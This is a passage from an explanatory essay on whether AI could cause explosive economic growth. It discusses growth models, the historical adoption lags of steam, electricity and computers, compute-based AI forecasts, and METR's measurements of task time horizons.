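where σ is the combined weight in production of all inputs, other than technology, that increase when output does. The other term, φ, describes how past progress affects research, and a negative value means that research gets harder. Roodman gives capital, population and education a weight of 0.3 each, so σ is 0.9. US data for 1930–2015 suggest a φ of about −3, which is severe: each time technology doubles, the same research spending adds only an eighth as much to it. Even so, the left-hand side comes to 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, and growth runs away. If population stops responding to output, σ falls to 0.6 and the total to 0.85, so growth settles down.

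The equation also shows how AI could restart the acceleration. If AI systems could do all the work that people do, including research, an economy could use extra output to build more computers, which would serve as extra researchers. Their ideas would then raise output further, even if the human population did not grow. In Roodman's example, σ would return to 0.9. However, his equations let plentiful inputs make up for scarce ones more easily than many economists think is realistic. This assumption matters a lot if AI can do only some of the work.

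### Electricity, computers and AI

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate about AI that can do most or all human tasks, the economist Matt Clancy doubts that such AI would break the pattern of steady growth so dramatically. He points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed everyday life, yet their effects are almost impossible to spot on a chart of US growth. Tamay Besiroglu replies that none of them could replace human labour in general, so the supply of workers and inventors still depended on births. Biology limits population growth to a few per cent a year, but no such limit applies to computer chips.

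Clancy answers that machines have been taking over mental work for a long time. Books pass on knowledge that people once had to explain face to face, and computers replaced the clerks who did calculations by hand. People moved to other tasks, and growth stayed steady. He agrees that full automation, or a much faster pace of partial automation, would be different. Assuming AI that capable exists, he puts a 10–20% chance on growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65%.

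The history of electricity and computing is good evidence against the idea that every sufficiently important technology speeds up growth. It is much weaker evidence against Besiroglu's claim, because his theory also predicts that those technologies would not speed up growth. The modern record can't confirm his theory's most important prediction either, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture researchers.

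*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions whether modern growth is even exponential. It finds strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by a steady amount instead of a steady percentage. In the equation for *y* above, this corresponds to a *B* of −1, so the growth rate falls as productivity rises. If this finding is right, growth will gradually slow by default. But the data all come from economies where humans do the research, so they can't show what would happen if AI did it.

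### Davidson's probability

Davidson gives more weight to steady growth when forecasting the near future, since the recent data are better, and more weight to the long acceleration when looking further ahead. He thinks the best explanation of the steady period is that a growing number of researchers has offset the fact that ideas are getting harder to find. If that is right, economic growth will slow as population growth slows, unless AI takes over the research.

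In 2021, he put the probability of 30% growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He combined a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate was higher, about 25% in his summary and about 30% in the full report, but he called it unstable. In the summary, he gave a higher central estimate, about 40%, for stagnation, in which the world economy would take around 50 years to double.

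These numbers depend only slightly on the fitted curves. Davidson takes the loop seriously because of history, but his probability depends on when AI will be able to replace workers and whether something else would then hold growth back. Progress in AI since 2021 bears mainly on the first question. Someone certain that such AI will arrive in time would still have to decide whether one in three is about right for the second question.

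### Whether 30% growth is too strange to believe

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks 30% growth is very unlikely, partly because it would be so extreme. If income doubled every 2.5 years, people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years. Average US income today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Jones concludes that those 25 years would have to produce ten times the gains of all human history.

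The number of times history would have to repeat itself depends on the measure, however. Jones divides the new 1,000-fold rise by the 100-fold rise from subsistence to today, which gives 10. Measured in orders of magnitude, the new rise is three and the old one was two, so history would repeat itself one and a half times. In dollars, the new gain would be about 1,000 times the old one. Orders of magnitude are the more useful measure if each percentage gain is about equally hard to achieve. If productivity rises by steady amounts, as *Is Growth Additive?* suggests, dollars are more useful, and 30% growth looks far more difficult. Davidson adds that much past progress went into feeding more people instead of making each person richer, so income per person understates what humanity has already achieved.

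Jones also objects to reasoning from ratios, because the ancient growth rate is uncertain. Growth rose tenfold if it started at 0.3%, but a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%. He prefers to say that growth has risen by about three percentage points. A rise of nearly 30 points would be unlike anything in history.

Davidson replies by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already increased tenfold, so it could do so again and reach 3%. The other calls this absurd because the economy would double about every 25 years. Growth did eventually reach 3%, so the example shows that people can fail to imagine things that later happen, and their poor intuitions about compound growth make this more likely. But Davidson chose the example knowing how it ended, and growth didn't reach 3% until about 1900. The sceptic would have been right throughout his own lifetime and his grandchildren's.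 Finding something hard to imagine is therefore poor evidence that it will never happen, but somewhat better evidence that it won't happen soon.

Jones's more specific objections deserve more weight. Doubling productivity every 2.5 years would probably mean replacing much of the world's equipment and infrastructure about as often. The owners of the old equipment, and workers whose skills lost their value, would try to stop the change. Davidson suggests an easier route that requires no new inventions. Some people already consume over $1 million worth of goods and services a year, around 100 times the world average, and bringing everyone up to that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. Jones considers this a different argument, because poor countries have often failed to adopt existing technology for reasons such as corruption and conflict, which AI would not obviously fix.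 He does find a decade of 30% growth more plausible than several decades of it.

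## How long steam, electricity and computers took

Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology, one that comes to be used across most of the economy. Each took decades to go from a working machine to a clear effect on productivity. This history is evidence about timing, whereas Clancy's point that electricity and computers barely show on a chart of US growth is about the size of their effects.

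| Technology | Working version | Wide use | Clearest effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Level with water power by 1830 | 1850–70 |
| Electricity, US factories | Power on sale from 1882 | Half of factory drive by about 1919 | 1919–29 |
| Computers, US | 1940s; personal computers, 1973 | "Everywhere" by 1987, according to Robert Solow | 1996–2001 |

### Steam engines that were not yet good enough

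*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. Part of the effect came from giving each worker more steam power. The paper calculates this part by multiplying the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income earned from owning steam engines. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but the income share was only 0.1%, so the contribution was 0.004 percentage points a year. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew a little more slowly, at 3.9% a year, but the income share had risen to 2.2%, so the contribution was about 20 times as large.

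The other part comes from steam power getting cheaper. One steam horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Britain had 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was worth about £38 million a year, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year.

Steam, including railways, added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1800, 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, and 0.38 at its peak between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the delay after Watt's patent at about 80 years, but in the published version of the paper (Crafts 2004) he dates the peak to about a hundred years after the patent.

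Steam took so long mainly because early engines were expensive to run. A Lancashire textile mill paid as much for a steam horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, and water power remained the better choice for many businesses. High-pressure engines eventually used well under half as much coal as Watt's engine, but they needed stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

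### Rebuilding the factory around electric motors

Electric motors improved much faster, but factories still took about 40 years to get the main benefit. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains why, using accounts from engineers and factory owners of the time.

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, work could stop throughout the factory.

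At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver but did not change how people worked.

From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off any group that wasn't in use, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%. Owners who considered only the fuel savings had little reason to replace a working steam engine.

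The larger gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, move them when the product changed, and run cranes above them. Buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer had to hold up the shafts. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to install motors, so an average factory might have gained less. But even a much smaller increase in output would have been worth more than the fuel.

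Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove US factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before growing by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause rather than a few chance inventions.

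Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge. David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Cheaper power from large utilities and a strong market for investment in the 1920s also helped. Without the war and the new immigration laws, the surge might have come later or been smaller, so the 40-year delay did not depend on electric motors alone.

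### Computers and the revival of the 1990s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." One explanation, which *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) assesses, is that computers were still too small a share of GDP and of the country's stock of equipment and buildings to add much to productivity growth. Steam's early contribution was close to zero for the same reason.

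Crafts compares steam with information and communications technology (ICT), which covers computers, software and telecoms equipment. The ICT estimates come from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The table divides growth in US labour productivity into its sources, in percentage points a year.

| Source | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ICT per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
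| Productivity gains in making ICT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More of other kinds of capital | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| TFP elsewhere in the economy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

ICT already accounted for half of productivity growth in 1974–90, when Solow could not see computers in the productivity statistics. Growth was disappointing because everything else contributed so little. Crafts suggests the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers. Part of ICT's lead over steam arises because US statisticians count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computing equipment, but correcting for this would reduce the lead by less than 0.2 percentage points.

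Labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points after 1995, and the two ICT rows account for all of the increase. TFP growth in the rest of the economy slowed slightly, but it should have risen if the revival had come from firms reorganising around computers, as factories had around motors. Something unrelated could have lowered it at the same time, but on these figures the revival looks more like a boom in making and buying computers. The revival had faded by the mid-2000s.

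### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives another reason why the benefits of reorganising may be hard to see. It argues that a new general-purpose technology requires firms to spend heavily on training, new procedures and redesigned products. National accounts count the wages of the people doing this work but mostly leave out the value of what it creates, so firms seem to be using more labour to produce less.

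Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the factory instead, and output falls to 90. In the third year, all 100 make machines again, and the redesigned factory produces 120. Official productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. If statisticians had counted the redesign as output, they would have recorded no fall and a later rise of 20%. They would also have credited part of that rise to the investment in the redesign, leaving a productivity gain of less than 20%. Plotted over time, the official figures dip and then climb, roughly in the shape of a J.

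Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used firms' stock-market value to infer how much of this investment the accounts left out. Including the missing investment related to computer hardware and software raised the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. If they are right, official figures were still understating productivity more than 40 years after the first personal computers. Firms kept reorganising, so the accounts continued to leave out new investment even as earlier investment paid off.

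The J-curve makes weak productivity figures poor evidence that AI is failing, but they aren't evidence that it is succeeding either, because a technology that wastes workers' time would also produce a dip. The theory could even explain why TFP growth outside ICT slowed after 1995, if firms were then investing more than ever in reorganising. Because it is so flexible, it is difficult to test with national data alone. It also doesn't predict how long the dip should last, so a forecaster has to estimate that from other evidence.

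### Adoption lags across many technologies

Three technologies are a small sample, and economists chose to study them because they turned out to be important. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They inferred when each country adopted a technology from how far its usage curve had flattened, rather than looking up when the first example arrived. Their model implies that use grows steeply soon after adoption and then more gradually. For steam and motor ships, this method gave adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35, with a standard deviation of 39 years, so the lag in any particular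 case could be far from the average.

For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter. This trend began long before computers. Half of the countries in the sample adopted personal computers and the internet within 15 years. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot continue forever, because the lag would eventually reach zero.

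*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years overall, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But some recent inventions spread slowly, with lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

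Some of these differences depend on the starting date chosen for each technology. The lag for solar power runs from the first silicon cell in 1954, and the lag for electric cars runs from a General Motors prototype shown in 1973. Neither technology was close to being competitive at its starting date. The lag for 4G runs from the first commercial service in 2009, after the engineering was finished. The 4G data also count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. AI would count as a slow technology, like solar power, if its lag ran from the laboratory programs of the 1950s, but it could be one of the fastest if the lag ran from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

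An adoption lag also ends well before the economic effect, because it measures only the time until a country starts using a technology. US factories started using electric motors more than 30 years before productivity surged. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

### AI as a normal technology

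The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will shape how AI spreads, and that its effects will come gradually even if progress in the laboratory is fast. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they consider electricity and the internet normal too.

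Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods, such as a better language model, from the development of useful applications and from adoption by people and organisations. Different factors limit the speed of each. Developers of an application often have to learn from how it performs in real use, and where mistakes are dangerous they can only expand its use slowly. The speed of adoption then depends on how fast people can learn new skills and organisations can change their habits, rules and structure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the electrification of factories as a case where adoption took decades.

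One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It seemed accurate when Epic developed it, but it missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it at a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged cases doctors already suspected. A more powerful model would not necessarily have avoided this mistake. Someone had to discover it by watching the tool work, which takes time.

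In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who expect far faster change. The five agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. The history of electricity is therefore a reasonable guide to AI that still needs people to make it useful, and much of their dispute is about how long AI will stay that way.

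### Reasons AI might spread faster

Perhaps the most obvious difference is that AI needs little new equipment where people use it. A factory owner in 1900 who wanted the full benefit of electricity might have needed a new building, while an office today can use AI through the computers and networks it already has. The short lags for the internet and 4G support this reply for the first step, but they are weaker evidence about productivity. A motor was also fairly easy to install, and most of the delay came from rearranging the factory around it. Offices had to rearrange their work around computers too, and much of that involved software and procedures rather than buildings.

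A second reply is that capable AI could do part of the reorganising. An AI system might map how an insurer handles claims, write the software to connect its databases and train its staff. If it could do these things reliably, the historical lags would include delays that AI could partly remove. None of the three earlier technologies could reorganise a workplace for its own use, so history provides almost no evidence for or against this reply. The reply is most convincing for planning and programming, which take skilled labour that AI might supply, and less convincing for steps that depend on events outside the firm. For example, a hospital cannot know whether a sepsis tool works until patients fall ill, and its regulator may want to wait longer.

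New firms could also replace those that are slow to change. During electrification, many of the first factories to give groups of machines their own motors were new ones, such as a wheel factory built in Middletown, Connecticut, in 1897, whose six wings would have been awkward to power with shafts and belts. Manufacturing as a whole took another two decades to follow, and David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that were still serviceable. An AI start-up doesn't have to build a factory, so it might grow much faster. That advantage should matter most in software and professional services, and least in hospitals, schools and government, where a newcomer cannot easily take over the work.

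Only the first of the three replies has much evidence from recent technologies, and that evidence is mainly about access. The second would change the forecast most if it were true.

### From past lags to a date for AI

The simplest estimate is the year AI began to work plus the lag of an earlier technology. Candidates for that year include 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

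| Past technology | Years to the productivity effect | Starting in 2012 | Starting in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 80 | 2092 | 2102 |
| Electricity | 40 | 2052 | 2062 |
| Personal computers | 23 | 2035 | 2045 |

The estimate changes by 57 years depending on which technology is used, but by only ten depending on the starting year. The lag for computers also depends on where counting starts. It would be about 50 years, longer than electricity's, if counted from the first electronic computers of the 1940s instead of the personal computer.

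Projecting the shortening of lags instead would be as fragile as Hanson's attempt to date the next growth phase from three ratios. Each of the three lags in the table is roughly half the one before, so the next would be about 12 years, giving 2034 if AI began in 2022. The larger dataset gives conflicting estimates. The trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to all their technologies implies that countries would adopt something invented in 2022 after about eight years, but their trend for inventions since 1990, which rests on three generations of mobile network, implies less than two. Fitted to advanced economies alone, the long trend gives ten years, longer than for the world as a whole. Advanced economies have usually adopted technologies first, so the method clearly extrapolates too far. Even a correct answer would be a date for adoption, and the productivity effect would come later.

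Steam is probably the worst guide of the three. Its lag was so long mainly because engines improved slowly, and Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent to Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement of computer chips. AI has been improving quickly, so the cost of reorganising is more likely to hold it back. Electricity and personal computers are therefore the better comparisons, and they suggest a date between 2035 and the early 2060s, as long as AI still depends on people to put it to use.

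These dates apply only to effects as large as those of earlier technologies. Steam at its peak added 0.38 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and ICT about 1.8. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in the whole US private economy grew by about 2% a year, despite the surge in manufacturing. A forecaster cannot use these lags to date 30% growth, because none of the three technologies produced it.

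## Counting orders of magnitude in AI trends

The lags of steam, electricity and computing run from the year each technology began to work. To apply them to AI, a forecaster has to know when AI will be able to do most of the work in question. AI researchers usually estimate this by extending trends in AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls his version of this method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). In June 2024 he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

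### Aschenbrenner's count

To judge what further orders of magnitude might bring, Aschenbrenner uses the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a yardstick. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could barely count to five. GPT-4, released in 2023, beat most high-school students on school and college entrance tests. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Over those four years, effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as computing power, rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. If it rises by as much again, he expects a similar jump in ability.

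Two trends determine how long AI will take to transform the economy. Growth in computing power adds about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation, add roughly another 0.5. The two gains multiply, so their OOMs add up to about 1 a year, a tenfold increase.

Aschenbrenner also expects large gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work through a long task as an agent. He thinks unhobbling will turn chatbots into something like remote workers, but he leaves it out of his chart of effective compute.

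At 1 OOM a year, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner forecasts growth of about 100,000-fold, or 5 OOM, over four years, but his period ends in late 2027, nearly five years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The yardstick is also a range, from 4.5 to 6 OOM. At 1 OOM a year, effective compute would reach the low end by autumn 2027 and the high end only in early 2029.

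Aschenbrenner's evidence that more effective compute brings more ability is the long list of tests that AI models have mastered. When researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. Machine-learning researchers predicted minimal progress in a survey, but the best models solved half by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. People who doubted this trend have often been wrong. However, knowing how many OOM developers would add in that first year would not have been enough to predict that scores would reach 50%. The list therefore supports the direction of his forecast more than its date.

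### Computing power and algorithms since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a 25-fold increase, or 1.4 OOM, in 2.3 years, which is 0.6 OOM a year. This part of Aschenbrenner's count was therefore about right, if anything slightly low.

The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five months earlier, yet GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra training in reasoning than from making the model larger. Someone who tracked only the training compute of OpenAI's newest model would probably have recorded a decline.

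Algorithmic progress is harder to check because researchers can't observe it directly. They infer it from how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one, and their estimates range from a factor of about 3 a year to about 60. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM. The table adds 0.6 OOM a year of computing power to three possible rates of algorithmic progress.

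| Yearly gain from algorithms | Same gain in OOM | Effective compute, OOM a year | Years to gain 4.5–6 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.2–5.6 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8–3.8 |
| 60 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9–2.5 |

A second step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 will finish between mid-2027 and late 2028 if the lowest estimate is right, but had already finished by September 2025 if the highest is right.

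Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train on that model's answers and copy the methods that worked, so catching up may get cheaper much faster than the best models improve. Cheaper imitation affects how soon firms can afford a given ability, but the best models determine when AI first has it. Training that turns a chatbot into an agent is also hard to classify, since it could count as a better algorithm or as unhobbling. A forecaster who counts it as both will overestimate progress.

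Aschenbrenner's prediction that chatbots would become agents has held up well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, although humans remain central to the research. His deadline for AI that can do a researcher's whole job has not yet passed.

### Where to put the end point

Aschenbrenner sets his end point by analogy with an earlier jump. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it from biology. In her draft report on "biological anchors", she used several natural processes as guides to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI.

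One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns. If the brain carries out about 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds (about 30 years), the total is about 10^24. A much larger anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41. The other anchors fall between these two and depend on how much experience an artificial network comparable to the brain would need. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she later moved to about 2040.

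The two anchors are 17 OOM apart, which would take 17 years to cross at Aschenbrenner's rate. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the lower anchor, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, partly because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children. The anchors show how wide a range is defensible but do little to narrow it. Forecasts of this type have nevertheless moved to earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, reports that forecasting models based on computing power now predict that AI able to do most economically valuable work will arrive in the 2030s. It adds that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to check such models against.

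The end point is hard to place because an OOM of effective compute measures an input, and the ability gained from each one isn't fixed. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts AI ability with temperature, where one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. AI ability has no such unit. Benchmark scores are related to ability but not identical to it, so equal increases in a score may correspond to very unequal improvements. Aschenbrenner's school ages have the same problem. Another 5 OOM could turn the smart high-schooler into an expert or into a somewhat smarter high-schooler, and the OOM count would be correct either way.

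Forecasters don't need a universal unit of ability, however. An insurer that wants to automate claims handling only has to know whether a system can settle claims reliably. That suggests measuring AI by the tasks it can complete.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and the model may finish them much sooner.

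METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

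where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half.

A model with a 50% chance of success overall can still be reliable on some tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This makes the model more useful to employers than a 50% chance on every task would, if they can learn which tasks it gets right.

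The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers imply a *k* of about 0.58, which puts the horizon at just under seven minutes for 90% success and about seven seconds for 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the seven-second figure only illustrates the shape of the curve.

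### How fast the horizon doubles

The first five rows of the table come from METR (2026), which published revised estimates in January. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra (2026) wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
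| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend starts. It is 196 days for the trend starting in 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, which correspond to about 4-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth per year.

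The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks. With its previous set, METR had estimated 165 days for the period since 2023. For the January revision, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed others. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper even though the models were the same.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds another distortion by re-analysing METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are one OOM. The best models passed through the easier range after GPT-4, so their time horizons may have exaggerated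 how fast they were improving.

The easy stretch doesn't explain all of the recent speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, with a horizon of an hour. The rise from there to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours was 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals are too few to establish the rate, but they suggest that a doubling time of about four months isn't due only to the short tasks.

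*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expects this slowdown because developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, as rapidly as they have been. A company could increase this training far faster than its total computing power while the training used only a small part of that total, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

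Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to choose a rate. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The seven-month trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case the pace had increased. Getting from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings. Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was measured at about 12 hours, which covered about 1.3 of them. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

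### From 16 hours to a year

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Sixteen hours is therefore a convenient starting point for extrapolation. From there, a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, and a year (about 2,000 hours) is 7.0 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a one-year horizon |
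|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | 20 |
| 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| 7 months | 24 | 49 |

If the horizon doubles every four months from May 2026, it will reach one month in July 2027 and one year in September 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach those lengths in May 2028 and June 2030. All four dates are earlier than someone expecting linear progress would predict. They follow from the assumed rates, but the starting value, the future rate and the meaning of the result are all uncertain.

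The starting value is uncertain because METR has few long tasks. Its January set contained 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is more than a year of progress, enough to go from 16 hours to a month. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

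METR has since tried to extend its time horizon plot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

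This matters for the extrapolation because month-long and year-long jobs usually require more judgement than short ones. Someone with a year to work has to decide what to do next, notice when a plan has failed and sometimes change the goal. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't quickly check a choice of research direction. So the trend for checkable tasks could continue until AI can do year-long ones, even if AI still can't do most people's jobs for a week.

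A 50% success rate is also too low for much paid work. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, but from a much lower starting point. If the seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 at 99% were right, and the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach an eight-hour day in four years, or in seven years if each doubling took seven months. Not every job needs 99%, since people can check an AI's work or ask it to try again. How much a lower success rate matters depends on what checking costs and how much damage the missed mistakes do.

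### Benchmark tasks and ordinary jobs

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score the answers. Its human testers resemble new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so an experienced employee might finish an "eight-hour" task in far less than eight hours.

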